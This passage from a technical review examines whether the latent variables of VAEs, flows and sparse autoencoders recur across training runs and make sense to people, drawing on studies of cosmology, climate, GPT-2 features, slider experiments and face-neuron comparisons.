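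Lin and colleagues interpret a high value of the first latent variable as strong black hole feedback, meaning that growing black holes release a lot of energy into the surrounding gas. They link the second variable to supernovae. These names rest partly on correlations with the simulations' settings, and the paper counts a correlation above 0.15 as strong. A correlation that low is a weak basis for a name that should survive retraining. If a latent variable has a correlation of 0.15 with a setting and 0.84 with its counterpart in another training run, the counterpart's correlation with that setting could be anywhere from −0.41 to 0.66.

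A more direct test supports the first variable's name, at least in the published model. The encoder gave this variable the same low value, −1.51, for a simulation with no black holes and for one whose black holes lacked their most effective form of feedback. Encoding these two simulations with the other nine models would be a good test of whether the name applies to those models too. The name may not apply to all kinds of simulation, because the first variable rises with the share of massive black holes in two of the families but falls with it in a third.

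### Fifty models of the tropical Pacific

In *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder*, Wisinski, Molina and colleagues (2026) trained a β-VAE with 20 latent variables on a 500-year climate simulation. Each of the simulation's 6,000 months had three maps: sea surface temperature, heat stored in the upper ocean, and the radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere, which indicates where tall storm clouds are. They interpreted all 20 latent variables of one network and related many of them to El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, or its cool counterpart, La Niña.

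They then trained 50 more networks with different seeds and matched each one to the network they had interpreted. The latent variables agreed much less between runs than the reconstruction errors, which varied by only about 1% of their average. Looking only at the errors would therefore have understated the effect of the seed.

| Study | Latent variables | Mean matched correlation | Expected after a random rotation |
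|---|---|---|---|
| Matter in the universe | 2 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Tropical Pacific | 20 | about 0.5 | a little over 0.4 |

Agreement also depended on the variable. Variable 1, which resembles an El Niño centred in the eastern Pacific, had an average correlation of 0.65 with its counterparts, and variable 17, which mostly concerns the atmosphere, had 0.64. Wisinski and colleagues suggest that these two recur more reliably because they represent the dominant variability linked to El Niño. Variables 4 and 7 had the lowest averages, at 0.44. Variable 7 can be interpreted as variability centred in the central Pacific, yet it agreed with its counterparts hardly better than a randomly rotated axis would. Even for variable 1, a correlation of 0.65 means a linear prediction from the counterpart would account for only 42% of the variance.

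The importance of the leading variable also varied between runs. For each run, Wisinski and colleagues found the latent variable whose removal most altered the reconstructed sea temperatures. Removing it changed the reconstruction by 12.6% of its variance on average and by 14.7% in the interpreted network, but by 40.7% in one run. They did not simply average the contributions of matched variables across runs, because matched variables may not be equivalent.

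Their choice of β may have contributed to the disagreement. They used 0.0005 because values between 0.01 and 1 concentrated the information in a few latent variables. Rolínek and colleagues found that the push towards orthogonal directions becomes negligible when β is too small, so the setting that kept all 20 variables in use may also have left their axes weakly constrained. Repeating the 50 runs with a larger β would test this.

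### Comparing what the variables do to an image

Two latent variables can be almost perfectly correlated and still have different effects when changed. Suppose that images vary in two independent properties, a and b, each with variance 1, which change the pixels by equal amounts in perpendicular directions. In one training run, the two latent variables encode a and b. In another, they encode a and b + 0.1 sin(40a). The first variables of the two runs are identical, and the second variables have a correlation of 0.998.

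In the second run, however, a small change in *a* with the other variable held fixed also changes *b*, by up to four times as much. The ripple is too small to affect the correlation but steep enough to change the direction in which an image moves. Real decoders are unlikely to have such a regular ripple, but any steep, small-scale difference between two codes has the same effect.

Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, therefore compare runs through their decoders. A latent traversal traces a curve, which they call a coordinate line, through the space of possible images. At each of 256 training images, they calculate the directions of all the coordinate lines and adjust them by the smallest amount that makes them exactly perpendicular. They then take the squared cosine of the angle between a direction in one run and a direction in the other, average it over the images, and match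 the variables across runs. A value of 1 means the two variables move every image in the same or exactly opposite directions. In the example with the ripple, both variables would score about 0.45.

Galperin and Köthe count a coordinate as stable if its score is at least 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 45°. They call this threshold conservative because features below it can still look similar in different runs. For images with thousands of pixels, two directions 45° apart are much closer than chance. But a direction that is 45° off is an equal mix of the original direction and something else, so a variable can pass the test and still need a different name.

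They applied the measure to small celebrity photographs with 2,352 colour values each. They tuned four kinds of VAE to have as many stable latent variables as possible. They also trained normalizing flows, which have as many latent variables as the image has colour values, both with and without a penalty for non-orthogonal directions. The table shows the average number of coordinates that two runs shared and a score for how well the coordinates separate labelled attributes of the faces.

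| Model | Latent variables | Stable coordinates | Attribute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on noisy images | 2,352 | 653 | 0.52 |
| Flow with the penalty at strength 1 | 2,352 | 121 | 0.72 |
| Flow with the penalty at strength 0.1 | 2,352 | 25 | 1.00 |
| FactorVAE | 32 | 15.7 | 0.72 |
| Model of Chen and colleagues | 32 | 10.3 | 0.44 |
| β-VAE | 32 | 9.7 | 0.46 |
| VAE with a gradually rising information limit | 32 | 5.4 | 0.40 |
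| Ordinary flow | 2,352 | 0 | 0.00 |

Between a sixth and a half of the VAEs' latent variables were stable, even after the VAEs were tuned for stability. Increasing the number of latent variables from 32 to 64 did not raise the highest number of stable ones.

Models with more stable coordinates did not always have more meaningful ones. PCA had by far the largest number of stable coordinates, while the flow with the best attribute score had only 25. Galperin and Köthe describe the features of a flow trained with a still weaker penalty, 0.01, as interpretable, yet on average only 4 recurred between runs. A person could use the traversals of one such network to name many of its variables sensibly, then retrain it and find nearly all of those variables replaced by others.

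The network's design also mattered, because an objective that favors particular axes helps little if the network cannot easily reach them. The flows had 12 layers that could learn to mix all the variables, which made the latent axes easier to turn. In a shorter training run, the flow with the penalty had 46.7 stable coordinates when all 12 layers could learn, 9.0 when only the last one could, and 3.3 when none could.

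### Distances along the decoded surface

Many scientists care less about individual latent variables than about which items lie close together, but this can also change when a model is retrained. Syrota and colleagues trained the same kind of model twice on measurements of gene activity in brain cells. Both runs grouped the cells into similar clusters, but the distances between the clusters changed significantly. A biologist who inferred from one run that two cell types were closely related might have concluded the opposite from the other.

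Syrota and colleagues propose to keep the trained model and change how distances are measured. Their method uses the decoder to work out how much the data change along a path between two codes. For a very small step dz in the code, the length is

√(dzᵀ JᵀJ dz)

where J is again the decoder's Jacobian. The matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric, because it takes a way of measuring distances between data and carries it back to the codes. If the decoder stretches one latent dimension by a factor of 2 and a perpendicular one by a factor of 1, a step of 0.1 has a length of 0.2 in the first dimension and 0.1 in the second.

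The length of a path is the sum of its small steps, and the distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them, called a geodesic. This differs from the straight-line distance between the decoded items. If a decoder's outputs formed a half circle of radius 1, the ends of the half circle would be 2 units apart in a straight line but about 3.14 units apart along the curve. The straight line passes through points that the decoder never produces.

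### Why relabelling leaves these distances unchanged

The twist in the earlier example relabels the code (1, 0) as (0.71, 0.71) and the code (2, 0) as (0, 2). The model still generates the same data, but the ordinary distance between the two codes rises from 1 to 1.47.

Measured along the decoded surface, the distance stays the same. Let A be the map from the first model's codes to the second's. A small step dz in the first code becomes the step J_A dz in the second, where J_A is the Jacobian of A. Decoding a code with the first model gives the same image as relabelling it and decoding it with the second, so the chain rule gives

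J₁ dz = J₂ J_A dz

Both steps therefore change the image by the same amount. The twist bends the straight path between the two codes into part of a spiral, but the images along it stay the same and in the same order. Every path in one model has a counterpart of equal length in the other, so the shortest paths are equally long. Syrota and colleagues prove that angles and volumes measured this way are also unchanged.

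They also prove that ordinary distances between codes can be identifiable only if the decoded surface is flat, in the sense that a rolled-up sheet of paper is flat and a globe is not. Using ordinary distances therefore requires restricting the decoder.

### The test with 30 models and 100 pairs

In practice two trained models never generate exactly the same data, so Syrota and colleagues tested whether the distances were more stable in real training runs. They trained 30 models with different seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 random pairs of test images in each model. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across the 30 models by its mean.

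To find a geodesic, they started from a straight line between two codes and added an adjustable smooth curve. They decoded a series of points along the path and adjusted the curve to minimise the sum of squared differences between neighbouring outputs. At each point they chose at random among eight decoders, so disagreement between decoders made a path longer. This steers the path away from regions with little training data.

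The test used images of three handwritten digits, two latent variables and a decoder built so that no two codes give the same output. A repeat used celebrity photographs, 64 latent variables and an ordinary decoder. In both cases, geodesic distances varied less between training runs than straight-line distances did.

The paper states its statistical test confusingly. Its null hypothesis is that geodesic distances vary less than ordinary ones, and it treats a p-value of 1.00 on both data sets as strong evidence for that hypothesis. A p-value of 1.00 means only that the data gave no reason to reject it. The evidence comes from the t-statistics, −8.64 for the digits and −22.33 for the photographs. If the null hypothesis were instead that geodesic distances vary at least as much as ordinary ones, both p-values would be far below 0.001.

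These statistics probably overstate the certainty, because all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models and so are not independent. Using eight decoders could also have made the geodesic distances steadier by averaging out the decoders' differences, while the ordinary distance between codes uses no decoder. The measure also counts a run in which every distance is 10% longer as variation, although this would not change which items are closest together. Comparing how often the nearest neighbours changed would be more useful to the biologist.

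### What the method costs

Like the theorem of Xi and Bloem-Reddy, the proof requires an injective decoder, which an ordinary VAE may not have. The result for celebrity photographs suggests that the method can still help, but the proof does not cover that case.

The user also has to choose how to measure small differences between data, and this choice affects the result. Syrota and colleagues argue that most data come with units of measurement, which makes the choice easier, and that it is better to make it openly. This works less well for photographs, where squared pixel error can count a slight change of lighting as larger than a smile. Two runs could therefore agree closely on distances that don't match human judgments of similarity.

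These distances also take a lot of computation, because each requires its own optimization. Measuring 100 pairs in 30 models takes 3,000 optimizations, and comparing 1,000 cells with one another would take almost half a million. Averages are also harder to define. The natural replacement for the mean of a group is the point with the smallest average squared distance to its members, and a curved surface can have more than one such point.

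The method's main limitation is that it does not produce variables that can be named. It can show that two faces are similar according to the model, but not that they differ in age. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to split the latent space into separate factors without a preferred set of coordinates. They suggest looking for the directions of greatest variation along the surface, a curved version of PCA, but these directions need not match human concepts any better than ordinary principal components do.

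### Sparse autoencoders

People who study language models face a similar problem. For each token, a word or part of a word, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder maps such a list to thousands of latent variables, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activations by adding up a direction for each nonzero variable. Researchers call these variables features and try to describe what each one responds to. A given sparse autoencoder always maps the same activations to the same code, because its encoder does not output a distribution to sample from.

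In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of GPT-2, an early language model. Each had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. Every run used the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed.

A feature counted as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose direction was within about 46° of it. This rule lets two features match the same counterpart, but one-to-one matching gave almost identical results. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

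Unstable features were active less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also tended to respond to the form of the text rather than its meaning. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 38.9% of unstable features but only 11.3% of stable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off features at random, removing unstable features worsened the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

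### The same region with different axes

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that features are unstable because each run divides roughly the same region of the activation space into different directions, rather than because the features are accidents that correspond to nothing in the language model. To test this, they found the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features. These directions accounted for the unstable features of other runs almost as well as for the first run's own.

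The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unstable features spread over an effective 59–65% of the available dimensions, and two regions that large would overlap a good deal by chance. A second test gives stronger evidence. A simple classifier trained to distinguish unstable features from the rest in one run worked nearly as well on another run, though its F1 score was only about 0.73 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect).

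Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data in which the mechanism was known. The data contained 100 true features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of these features lay in a single plane, where different sets of directions can explain the same data about equally well. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The mechanism can therefore make features unstable, though the researchers say it may not account for every unstable feature in a real language model.

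This resembles a VAE whose code is stable up to a rotation. A researcher could justifiably report that the same region recurs, but not that an individual feature within it is a basic unit of the language model.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few features recurred between runs. Automatic interpretation could still give high scores to the features' descriptions, so plausible descriptions did not reveal this instability.

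Longer training did not remove the instability either. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Changing the sparsity rule made more difference. An older kind of sparse autoencoder, which penalizes the total activation instead of fixing the number of active features, had only 0.3% unstable features at a similar level of sparsity, but it explained less of the variance in the activations (83.3%, compared with 89.2% for the main design). A new autoencoder built from the most reproducible features of several runs came close to the usual explained variance after brief further training, but that training made some of the features less reproducible.

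### Encoder noise and instability

Different initial weights are enough to lead training to different solutions when several solutions fit about equally well. Sparse autoencoders do not make the random draws that VAEs do, and in the GPT-2 experiment the order of the data was also fixed, yet a tenth of the features almost never reappeared in other training runs. A VAE's latent variables could therefore be unstable even without its random draws.

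In the comparison by Galperin and Köthe, the VAEs had encoder noise and stable coordinates, while the ordinary flows had neither. This fits the earlier analysis, in which independent noise in each dimension makes some axes better than others. But the VAEs also had far fewer latent variables and a different objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise. The experiments that changed only the encoder's covariance are better evidence that noise can help fix the axes.

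Noise in the data can have the opposite effect. Random pixel noise is equally strong in every direction, so it can hide the weak differences that would otherwise determine the axes. Galperin and Köthe demonstrated this with PCA, which has no random starting point. They made ten noisy copies of each training image and repeated the analysis with new noise. Two such analyses shared 653 directions, about as many as had more variance than the noise. With 500 noisy copies of each image, the number of shared directions rose to 1,252.

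## Studies of how people read latent variables

A latent variable can reappear in every training run and still make no sense to people. Disentanglement scores do not measure whether people understand a code either, because they compare it with the variables of the program that generated the data. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested understanding more directly in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, by giving people a task that is easier if the latent variables make sense.

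### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Each participant saw two images that the same decoder had produced from different codes. One was a fixed target, and the participant tried to make the other match it by moving sliders, one for each latent variable. The screen showed how well the two images agreed, as a percentage. A participant who was stuck could move on after 30 seconds of active work, or 45 seconds for handwritten digits.

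On dSprites the required agreement was 90%, which is demanding. If a white square 10 pixels wide is one pixel too far to the right, 20 of the 200 white pixels in the two images together differ, so the agreement is exactly 90%. If the squares do not overlap, the agreement is zero however far apart they are.

Ross and colleagues also made a data set called Sinelines, in which each item is a curve with 64 points. The height of the curve at time t is

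z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

so the five factors are the slope and height of a straight line, and the amplitude, frequency and phase of a wave added to it. For dSprites and Sinelines they compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and a decoder that received the true factors. All three had five sliders.

The MNIST digits have no known factors. The comparison on these digits included the model of Chen and colleagues, which penalizes total correlation, a version of it that also received each digit's label, and InfoGAN, which was designed to have readable latent variables. InfoGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The table shows the share of targets that people completed with five latent variables.

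| Network | dSprites | Sinelines | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 15% | 34% | 38% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% | 40% |
| InfoGAN | – | – | 51% |
| Model of Chen and colleagues | – | – | 62% |
| The same model with digit labels | – | – | 73% |
| Decoder with the true factors | 75% | 83% | – |

The study of synthetic data had 90 online workers, but 60 of them did a different task. Each figure for dSprites and Sinelines therefore comes from 15 people, who each had five targets. The MNIST study had 105 workers, with a separate group of 15 for each network, and each person had seven targets.

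The gap between the autoencoder and the true factors is large, and it remains significant after a strict correction for the paper's 435 statistical tests. The VAE's middle place on dSprites is less certain because its p-values, 0.0009 against the autoencoder and 0.003 against the true factors, are above the corrected threshold of 0.00011.

On MNIST, the VAE beat the autoencoder by only 2 percentage points. With 15 people per network and such varied scores, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −18 to 22 points. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that an ordinary VAE is easier to use on digits, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable benefit.

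The model with digit labels did best, though its lead over the autoencoder in completion also missed the corrected threshold (p = 0.0006). Its lead on a second measure, the error that built up while people worked, met the threshold. This model had a button for each digit, so participants could choose the right digit first and then adjust its style. Much of its advantage may come from having one control for a concept everybody already knew, rather than from clearer sliders.

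Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who completed none of the seven digits, which raised completion rates most for the hardest networks. With ten latent variables, they kept 42% of the people who used the autoencoder and 88% of those who used the model with digit labels. The published completion rates are 35% and 71%, but counting the excluded people as zeros would lower these rates to about 15% and 63%. Some of the excluded people who were given the labelled model had not noticed that they could use the buttons.

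### What the participants understood

Ross and colleagues also watched people think aloud as they did the task, three with the synthetic data and ten with the digits. One participant worked out all five dSprites factors on the first question when the sliders controlled the true factors, but could not tell what the sliders did when they controlled the autoencoder's latent variables.

With the VAE, this participant found a dial for size and two that were "moving the object in the diagonal way". Horizontal and vertical position change the image by similar amounts, so the training objective does little to favor them over diagonals. Moving the shape straight to the right required turning both dials, and because the relationship between the dials and the shape's position was nonlinear, the amounts needed depended on where the shape was. The participant found this confusing and resorted to trial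 and error.

DCI did not reflect this difficulty. The VAEs for dSprites and Sinelines both scored 0.40, but on a seven-point scale, people rated the dSprites VAE 2.0 points harder than the true factors and the Sinelines VAE only 0.07 points harder. On Sinelines, the participant who thought aloud quickly found one dial for slope and another for height, and had trouble only with the wave.

Participants who understood the sliders could set them one after another, knowing roughly which way to move each. The others moved one slider until the agreement figure stopped rising, then tried the next. One participant said this took so little thought that you could hold a conversation while doing it. Completing a target therefore doesn't prove that a participant understood the code, although the networks ranked in mostly the same order by completion rate as by participants' comments.

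A network could also make the task easier by producing a narrower range of images, since every target is one of its own outputs. Ross and colleagues found evidence against this explanation. The model with digit labels reconstructed images more accurately than the one without, so it presumably produced a wider range, yet people did better with it.

### Why guessing from still pictures failed

The other 60 workers in the synthetic study did a test closer to how people usually read latent variables. They saw an image and had to guess whether one latent variable was low, medium or high. To help them, half saw latent traversals and half saw groups of example images for each level.

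This test did not reliably separate the networks, because none of the differences in accuracy met the corrected significance threshold. On Sinelines with example images, people guessed correctly 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. On dSprites, accuracy was 61% for the autoencoder and 75% for the true factors.

Part of the problem was that some true factors are periodic. A rotation just above 0° is "low" and one just below 360° is "high", but the two images look almost the same. For rotation and phase, accuracy fell close to the 33% expected from guessing. Another difficulty was that one factor can hide another. If the amplitude z₃ is zero, frequency and phase have no effect on the curve. If the frequency z₄ is low, the wave is approximately

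z₃ sin z₅ + (z₃z₄ cos z₅)t

which is a straight line, so a change in amplitude looks like a change in slope.

The autoencoder sometimes produced "high" and "low" examples with so little variety that people could match them to the question at a glance. Participants said they compared pictures and did not try to work out what the variable meant.

The layout of a traversal also mattered. In a row of pictures read from left to right, people answered questions about vertical position almost perfectly but struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row. A variable can therefore seem hard to interpret in a published traversal because of how the pictures are arranged.

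### Limits of the slider study

Ross and colleagues tested one trained network of each type. Disentanglement scores vary so much between random seeds that another VAE trained with the same settings from a different seed might have been much easier or harder to use. The results are therefore stronger evidence about these particular networks than about the methods in general.

The study is also more than five years old, and its networks had only five or ten latent variables and were trained on simple black-and-white data. Ross and colleagues warn that dozens of sliders could overwhelm people. About 80% of the online workers had a university degree, and the participants who thought aloud were university students recruited through computer science mailing lists. Eight of the ten who worked on digits complained that the agreement figure did not match how similar the images looked to them, so some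 of the difficulty came from the scoring rather than the latent variables.

*LatentGandr* (2026) describes a pilot study in which every participant recreated target images with two interfaces for generative adversarial networks. One had sliders for the principal components of the whole latent space. The other let people pick a neighbourhood and adjust components calculated for that neighbourhood alone. The study compares ways of controlling a network, so it cannot show whether the individual latent variables of a VAE make sense to people.

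### The names people choose

Ross and colleagues let participants type a label beside each slider for the digits. Participants labelled one latent variable in the model of Chen and colleagues "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0", and another "diagonal", "rotate" or "4-5-3". Labels such as "4-5-3" describe a slider that morphs one digit into the next, which suggests that the variable mixed style with digit identity.

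People can use different labels for the same interpretation. "Closedness" and "2-0", for example, could both describe the ends of a stroke joining up. One participant said that you could know what you meant and still lack an agreed word for it. The labels for the digit buttons were more alike: "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit".

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) ran a larger naming study with faces, reported in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*. They showed 300 people traversals of 11 latent variables from a β-VAE and asked them to choose labels from 17 options, including "none of the above". On average, 32.1% of participants agreed on a label for a variable, compared with 11.8% by chance. Agreement ranged from 70.5% for the clearest variable to 10.9%, slightly below chance, for the least clear.

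The 32.1% agreement shows that the labels were not arbitrary, and Higgins and colleagues take it as validation that people can interpret the variables. But about two thirds of people did not choose the most common label, so a caption that calls a variable "age" may describe something that most viewers would have named differently.

Many published labels come from far fewer people. In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing* (2024), Soulos and Isik were the only raters for the 24 latent variables of a FactorVAE trained on celebrity photographs. They viewed each traversal on 15 different faces. They agreed on labels for 14 variables, accepted one rater's label for two more, and classed the remaining eight as entangled.

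A third of the network's variables had no usable name, even though this was probably close to a best case. Soulos and Isik had trained 480 networks and chosen the one with the highest UDR score, which measures agreement between runs, and they knew what kinds of variable such a network might have.

### Concepts that do not fit one variable each

A network could recover every generative factor perfectly and still not have one variable for each human concept. For example, a single variable for rotation has to jump somewhere on the circle, although a person rotating the object past that point sees nothing special in the image. Using the cosine and sine instead removes the jump, but then neither variable alone gives the angle, since a cosine of 0.5 fits both 60° and 300°.

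Categories cause a different problem. The ten digits have no natural order, so a continuous variable has to arrange them arbitrarily and pass through shapes that are not digits. Giving each digit its own on-off variable avoids this, but then ten variables represent a single concept.

Concepts can also depend on each other in the data. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with horizontal and vertical position. The coordinates x and y are independent if points fill a square evenly, but not if they fill the shape of a butterfly. In both cases, people would still describe a point's position by how far across and how far up it is.

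A bow tie is a simple version of the butterfly. Suppose x runs from −1 to 1 and y can take any value between −|x| and |x|, so the range of y widens as x moves away from zero. The total correlation of x and y is 0.31 nats. Replacing y with y/|x|, the height as a fraction of the maximum at that x, reduces the total correlation to zero.

The independent code is harder to read. With the fraction held at 0.5, moving x from 0.2 to 0.8 also raises the point's height from 0.1 to 0.4, so the "horizontal" slider moves the point diagonally. If the objective adds a penalty of four times the total correlation, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, the loss is about 1.2 nats per image higher with the ordinary coordinates than with this code.

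Li and colleagues tested a similar case with 805 images of a square. The square never appeared in two triangular regions at the top and bottom of the image, and its size was independent of its position. Chen and colleagues' model, which is trained to make all its latent variables independent, mixed size with position. Li and colleagues' method divides the latent variables into groups and penalizes only dependence between groups, and it put position in one group and size in the other.

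The grouping tells a reader which variables hold the position, but it doesn't determine the axes within the group, so Li and colleagues had to apply a linear transformation before comparing the variables with the true coordinates. People can reasonably treat position as one concept or two, and someone who wants a slider for horizontal position alone may still not have one.

Li and colleagues list four ways meanings can correspond to latent variables. The face model of Soulos and Isik provides examples of the first three.

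| Correspondence | Example |
|---|---|
| One meaning, one variable | Skin tone |
| One meaning, several variables | Hair, which has five variables, including one for the parting and one for the hairline |
| Several meanings, one variable | Lighting and the width of the face |
| Several meanings, several variables | The size and position of the square in the model of Chen and colleagues |

Having several variables for one meaning can be useful. Li and colleagues found in experiments on celebrity photographs that a model with 12 separate variables used one of them for background colour, so a traversal could show only one path through the possible colours. With two or three variables in a group, the background could take a much wider range of colours.

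The way a dataset was collected can give one variable several meanings. In Soulos and Isik's face model, changing the variable for smiling sometimes added sunglasses too. They suggest this happened because celebrities who wear sunglasses in these photographs tend to be smiling.

### Alignment with a person's concepts

Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, likewise distinguishes the independent factors that unsupervised methods look for from the concepts that people perceive. Marconato and colleagues go further and argue that interpretability is a relation between a code's variables and a particular person's concepts, so no property of the code makes it interpretable by itself.

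Given the same image, a network encodes it as latent variables, while a person interprets it through concepts such as colour and shape. Neither set has to match the factors that produced the image. A colour-blind person may be unable to distinguish two wavelengths that affected the picture. Most people can see that an apple is red without knowing anything about the biological processes that make it look ripe.

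Marconato and colleagues call a code aligned if a person could transfer the names of their concepts to its variables without changing what the names mean. They imagine the person turning a knob for one concept, such as the size of an object, and watching how the latent variables respond. Formally, each variable M that the person is supposed to read must have the form

M = μ(G, N)

where G is a single concept and N is independent noise. The definition has two conditions:

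- M responds to no concept except G, and every concept that the code is supposed to cover has at least one such variable.
- As G increases, the average value of M either always rises or always falls.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second condition makes alignment stricter than disentanglement. Suppose a latent variable responds only to size, but its values for the six dSprites sizes, from smallest to largest, are 0.3, −1.1, 1.4, −0.2, 0.9 and −0.7. This variable is disentangled, and a program with a lookup table could read the size from it perfectly. But it is not aligned, because a person could not tell from a higher value whether the shape was larger or smaller.

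The second condition concerns averages, so a variable can meet it despite encoder noise. Alignment therefore justifies reading a mean code as "larger" or "smaller", but it does not make a single sampled code reliable.

The definition also works in only one direction, from the person's concepts to the latent variables, as Marconato and colleagues acknowledge. Participants in the slider study worked in the opposite direction. The difference matters for the second of Dai and Wipf's codes for age and gender, where the first variable is aligned with age but its traversal also changes gender. For a traversal to be readable, the other active variables must therefore be aligned too.

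Marconato and colleagues extend the definition to blocks of variables, which covers cases such as rotation. The cosine and sine of an angle each rise and fall as the angle increases, so neither is aligned on its own, but the pair can be aligned with the angle as a block. Variables within a block may mix in any way that the person can predict and work backwards from. A block that combined nose shape with sky colour would be much harder to follow.

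Marconato and colleagues say that user studies could assess what a person can predict. They regard a rotation of an object's coordinates as easy enough to follow. By that standard, two dials that each move the object diagonally could count as an aligned block for position. The participant who struggled with such dials gives some reason to doubt this, but that was only one person, and the dials were also nonlinear.

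In the most general version, one concept can cause another. Heating metal changes its colour, and a person who knows this expects a variable for colour to change when the temperature rises. Penalising dependence between the two variables would work against a relationship that is part of how the person understands them.

This account explains why a doctor and a patient may need different codes, but it is hard to apply. Measuring alignment requires examples labelled by each person, and Marconato and colleagues know of no suitable measure for concepts that affect one another. They also accept that alignment does not guarantee understanding, because people can be inattentive or have too much information to take in.

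But perfect alignment is often unnecessary. Marconato and colleagues note that alignment can be approximate and that it matters only for the concepts people need to discuss. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) uses latent traversals to find features that predict a label only because of how the dataset was assembled. In a set of chest X-rays, changing one latent variable that predicted COVID-19 changed the patient's distance from the scanner, and could also change how the lungs looked. A human judge could still see that the patient's position predicted the diagnosis. The judge has to look again after retraining, because the feature may move to a different latent variable.

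### Independent factors as natural concepts

In their study of faces, Higgins and colleagues suggest that the brain may itself learn to separate what it sees into meaningful factors without labels, much as a β-VAE does. If so, some axes would be natural for everyone with a similar visual system. If interpretability instead depended entirely on the reader, there would be little reason to expect any unsupervised method to find readable variables.

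Higgins and colleagues used earlier recordings of 159 neurons in a face-processing area of the brains of two macaques, made while the animals looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs, then predicted each neuron's firing rate from all the latent variables, using a regression that pushes small weights to zero. A neuron scored highly if nearly all the weight fell on one latent variable.

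The β-VAEs scored higher than every alternative, including ordinary VAEs, autoencoders, PCA, ICA and a hand-built model of faces. Higgins and colleagues also compared small groups of the neurons with the full set, and the β-VAEs scored about as well as those groups. One neuron tracked the variable for gender, and another tracked the variable for smiling. Across 400 β-VAEs, a network's UDR score had a correlation of 0.96 with how well it matched the neurons.

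In the most relevant test, Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with artificial ones, each a random weighted average of all 159, and the scores fell sharply. If the β-VAE had found only the right information, without the right axes, the scores should not have fallen so much. This is good evidence that some of its axes resemble those of individual neurons. The test would be less sensitive to small errors in the axes, because averaging 159 neurons mixes them far more than turning two axes by a few degrees would.

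The match covers only part of how the neurons represent faces. For about 10% of the neurons, a single latent variable explained more than half as much of the variation in firing as all 50 variables of the hand-built model together. Soulos and Isik say that only a handful of the neurons closely matched a single variable. Higgins and colleagues say that their β-VAE found too few dimensions to describe faces fully. The photographs were also unusually uniform, with frontal views, normal lighting and no strong expressions.

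It is also unclear whether independence explains the match. A β-VAE's objective favours axes that change the image in perpendicular directions, and the brain could favour similar axes for other reasons. The position example suggests that people can treat factors as separate concepts even when the factors are not independent, and the earlier example of red, green and blue showed that independent factors need not be natural concepts. Shared biology could still make some axes easier to recognise than others, which would fit the finding of 70.5% agreement on the name of one latent variable.

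A latent variable can also predict brain activity even when people cannot name it. Soulos and Isik used their latent variables to predict activity in brain scans of four people who had each viewed about 8,000 faces. In the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, the variables for skin tone and smiling predicted activity better than chance, and so did one of the eight variables that the raters could not name. Each point in a scan averages the activity of many neurons, so these data cannot show whether the activity of individual human neurons corresponds to single latent variables.

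## Tests of remedies: labels, post-processing and codes without noise

A remedy can tie the latent variables to concepts that people use or make the code of a single image easier to read, but it may not do both. Removing the encoder noise, for example, gives each image one fixed code, but the axes of that code may still not match any human concept.

### Labels and pairs of images

Labels supply information that the images alone do not contain. Suppose a network has ten latent variables and the size of a shape is a weighted sum of them plus an offset. If the code had no noise, eleven suitably varied images of known size would be enough to find the ten weights and the offset. A nonlinear relationship would require more images.

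Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, built labels into the training of a VAE. They followed a 2020 study by Locatello and colleagues and added a penalty that applies only to labelled images. They rescale the value of each factor to a number g between 0 and 1, and the penalty for the matching latent variable z is

−g ln s(z) − (1 − g) ln(1 − s(z)),  where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The penalty is smallest when s(z) equals g. If an image has a position of 0.8 and a size of 0.3, the latent values that minimize the two penalties are 1.39 and −0.85, and the penalties add up to 1.11. Rotating the axes by 45° changes the values to 0.38 and −1.58 and raises the total to 1.26. Training with the labels therefore penalizes a rotation that would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. The labels also determine which latent variable represents each factor and whether the variable rises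 or falls as the factor increases.

With labels for 1% of the training images, Marconato and colleagues reached very high alignment on dSprites and on MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm holding objects. For dSprites, 1% is still about 5,900 images. On celebrity photographs, where 1% is roughly a thousand images, the method did poorly at matching ten attributes, though alignment improved as the number of labels grew.

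A person can also label images with their own concepts, so labels are the most direct way to tie a variable to what that person means by a word. GlanceNets seek to match the generative factors instead of a person's vocabulary, which Marconato and colleagues list as a major downside in their later work on alignment. They consider how to collect that vocabulary an open problem.

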